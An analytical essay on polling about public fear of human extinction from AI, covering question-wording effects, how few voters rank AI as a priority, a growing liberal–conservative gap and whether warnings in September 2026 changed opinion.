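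Naming AI may raise the share of people who say they are concerned about extinction. In a 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction before any cause had been mentioned, and 46% were then concerned about extinction by AI. The second figure should be lower, because extinction by AI is only one kind of extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, which detailed takeover stories also invite. The same effect may have appeared in early 2026. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would, though a gap that small could be chance.

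Pollsters didn't ask for a probability in any of these questions, so we can't compare the public directly with the AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. The polls do show that most Americans no longer find the idea of extinction by AI absurd, but they are much weaker evidence that many people expect it.

### Why so few voters make it a priority

The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction by AI was likely but did not name AI as one of their two issues.

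These figures allow a closer look. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% did so without naming AI, about 2% did both. The other 4% named AI without expecting extinction. So the share who made AI a priority was

- 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% of those who thought extinction likely
- 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5% of everyone else

The inputs are rounded, so the gap between 7% and 5% may not be real. Voters who believed that AI will probably kill everyone were about as likely as other voters to put AI near the top of their list. Most of the voters who put it there were presumably thinking of jobs, children or electricity bills.

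Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most contact with AI. YouGov's April figures fit this explanation. Sixty-one per cent of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot, and 74% knew nobody who had lost work or pay because of it. Jain compares the issue to abortion, where polls gave little indication of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis would make people care about AI in the same way.

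The voters may also not have meant their answers seriously. People who say that several different ways the world could end are likely are not making forecasts they would plan their lives around. On this view, the 6% reflects what people believe better than the 27%, which mostly records passing thoughts.

A third possibility is that they meant it but saw nothing to vote for. In June 2026 neither party was offering to prevent extinction by AI, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar did not announce their bill to ban superintelligence until September. Nuclear weapons may be a useful comparison, because few people vote on them even though many think they are dangerous. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

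The poll can't separate these explanations, and each probably applies to some voters. Asking voters when they expect extinction would help, because putting rent and health care first is sensible for someone who expects it in two centuries but not for someone who expects it within five years.

"Don't care", in Jain's title, is an overstatement in any case, because each voter could name only two issues and AI might have been third on many lists. The 6% figure was also three months old when Coxon resigned and five months old at the November midterms. The September polls measured concern, which was high, rather than priority, so they don't show how much the 6% has changed.

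### The gap between left and right

For several years fear of extinction by AI hardly depended on politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61% and 44%. If three in ten adults call themselves liberal, their change of mind alone would add

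0.3 × 19 ≈ 6 points

to the national total.

Other polls also found Democratic voters more worried than Republican voters, but the size of the gap varied. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, and the two groups were equally likely to say "almost certain". Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question wasn't limited to extinction, so Democrats may have been thinking of jobs or the power of technology companies.

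The gap between the parties had opened before Coxon resigned. In February and March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 people, suggests that attitudes began to shift along party lines after late 2024, when Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust AI to act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%.

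One likely reason is that Trump returned to office in 2025, promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed the warnings about extinction. People often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support. But Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Age, sex, politics and everything else in its model explained only 8% of the differences between people, so most of the disagreement is still between people who vote the same way.

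The split matters to advocates because a treaty or a ban would need to survive changes of government. ControlAI found that a British legislator's party made little difference to how a briefing went. If fear of extinction becomes a liberal opinion in the United States, campaigners there may find that a legislator's party matters more.

### Outside the United States

Most of this polling is American. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of British and American surveys, finds that people in both countries may be more concerned than optimistic about AI, but the balance varies between surveys and many people are both. It also finds that most people in North America and Europe don't expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years.

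In May 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk to people in Britain about AI and grouped what they brought up by topic. Thirty-two per cent mentioned fraud, deepfakes and other misuse, and 26% mentioned ethics, fairness and the effect on society. One man over 55 from the north-west of England said it would "all end in chaos", but he was talking about the manipulation of social media and news. He would probably have told a pollster that he was very concerned about AI, and a campaigner might then have counted him as afraid of superintelligence.

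Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, whose experiments included British participants, likewise found much more concern about present harms than about extinction. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too. But the impact of AI includes far more than extinction, so the title doesn't show that British people had come to share Coxon's fear.

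### Did the warnings change minds?

A high figure after Coxon's posts shows a change in opinion only if someone asked the same question before them. The high figures of September look like a result of the posts, but *Politico*'s 63% has no earlier figure to compare it with. Neither does the 64% of Americans who thought in October that AI was developing too fast, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

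In Quinnipiac's poll of 30 September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought it would do more good. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed since its poll of 30 March. So people's expectations of how AI would affect their daily lives didn't noticeably change over a summer that included the loudest warning the public had ever heard about AI.

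That is some evidence against a large general effect, but the question is a poor test of whether this particular warning worked. A person could read Coxon's posts, begin to worry about extinction, and still expect AI to be useful for recipes and homework in the meantime.

YouGov's question about the human race is a much better test, but its published comparison for September is with 2023, and three years is far too long to isolate the effect of one week. Concern was also rising before anyone had heard of Coxon. It went from 36% to 45% in the 16 months to April 2026, or a little under 0.6 points a month. If it had simply continued at that pace for another five and a half months, it would have reached

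45 + 5.5 × 9/16 ≈ 48%

by the middle of September. Only a total well above 48% would suggest that the warnings had added anything, and with a margin of error of about 4 points, a small effect would be impossible to see. The straight line is itself generous to the trend, because most of the rise happened in a few months of 2025.

Other polls had also found the public turning against AI that year. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of it had worsened, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that a growing number of people saw more harm than good in it. Rutgers found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, a month before the resignation. People already angry with AI companies may have been quicker to believe the worst about them, so the warnings and the trend could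 have strengthened each other.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better baseline. The center put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, using a panel recruited by random sampling rather than one people choose to join. Both surveys were done before September, so a third would show whether opinion had since changed faster than it did between the first two.
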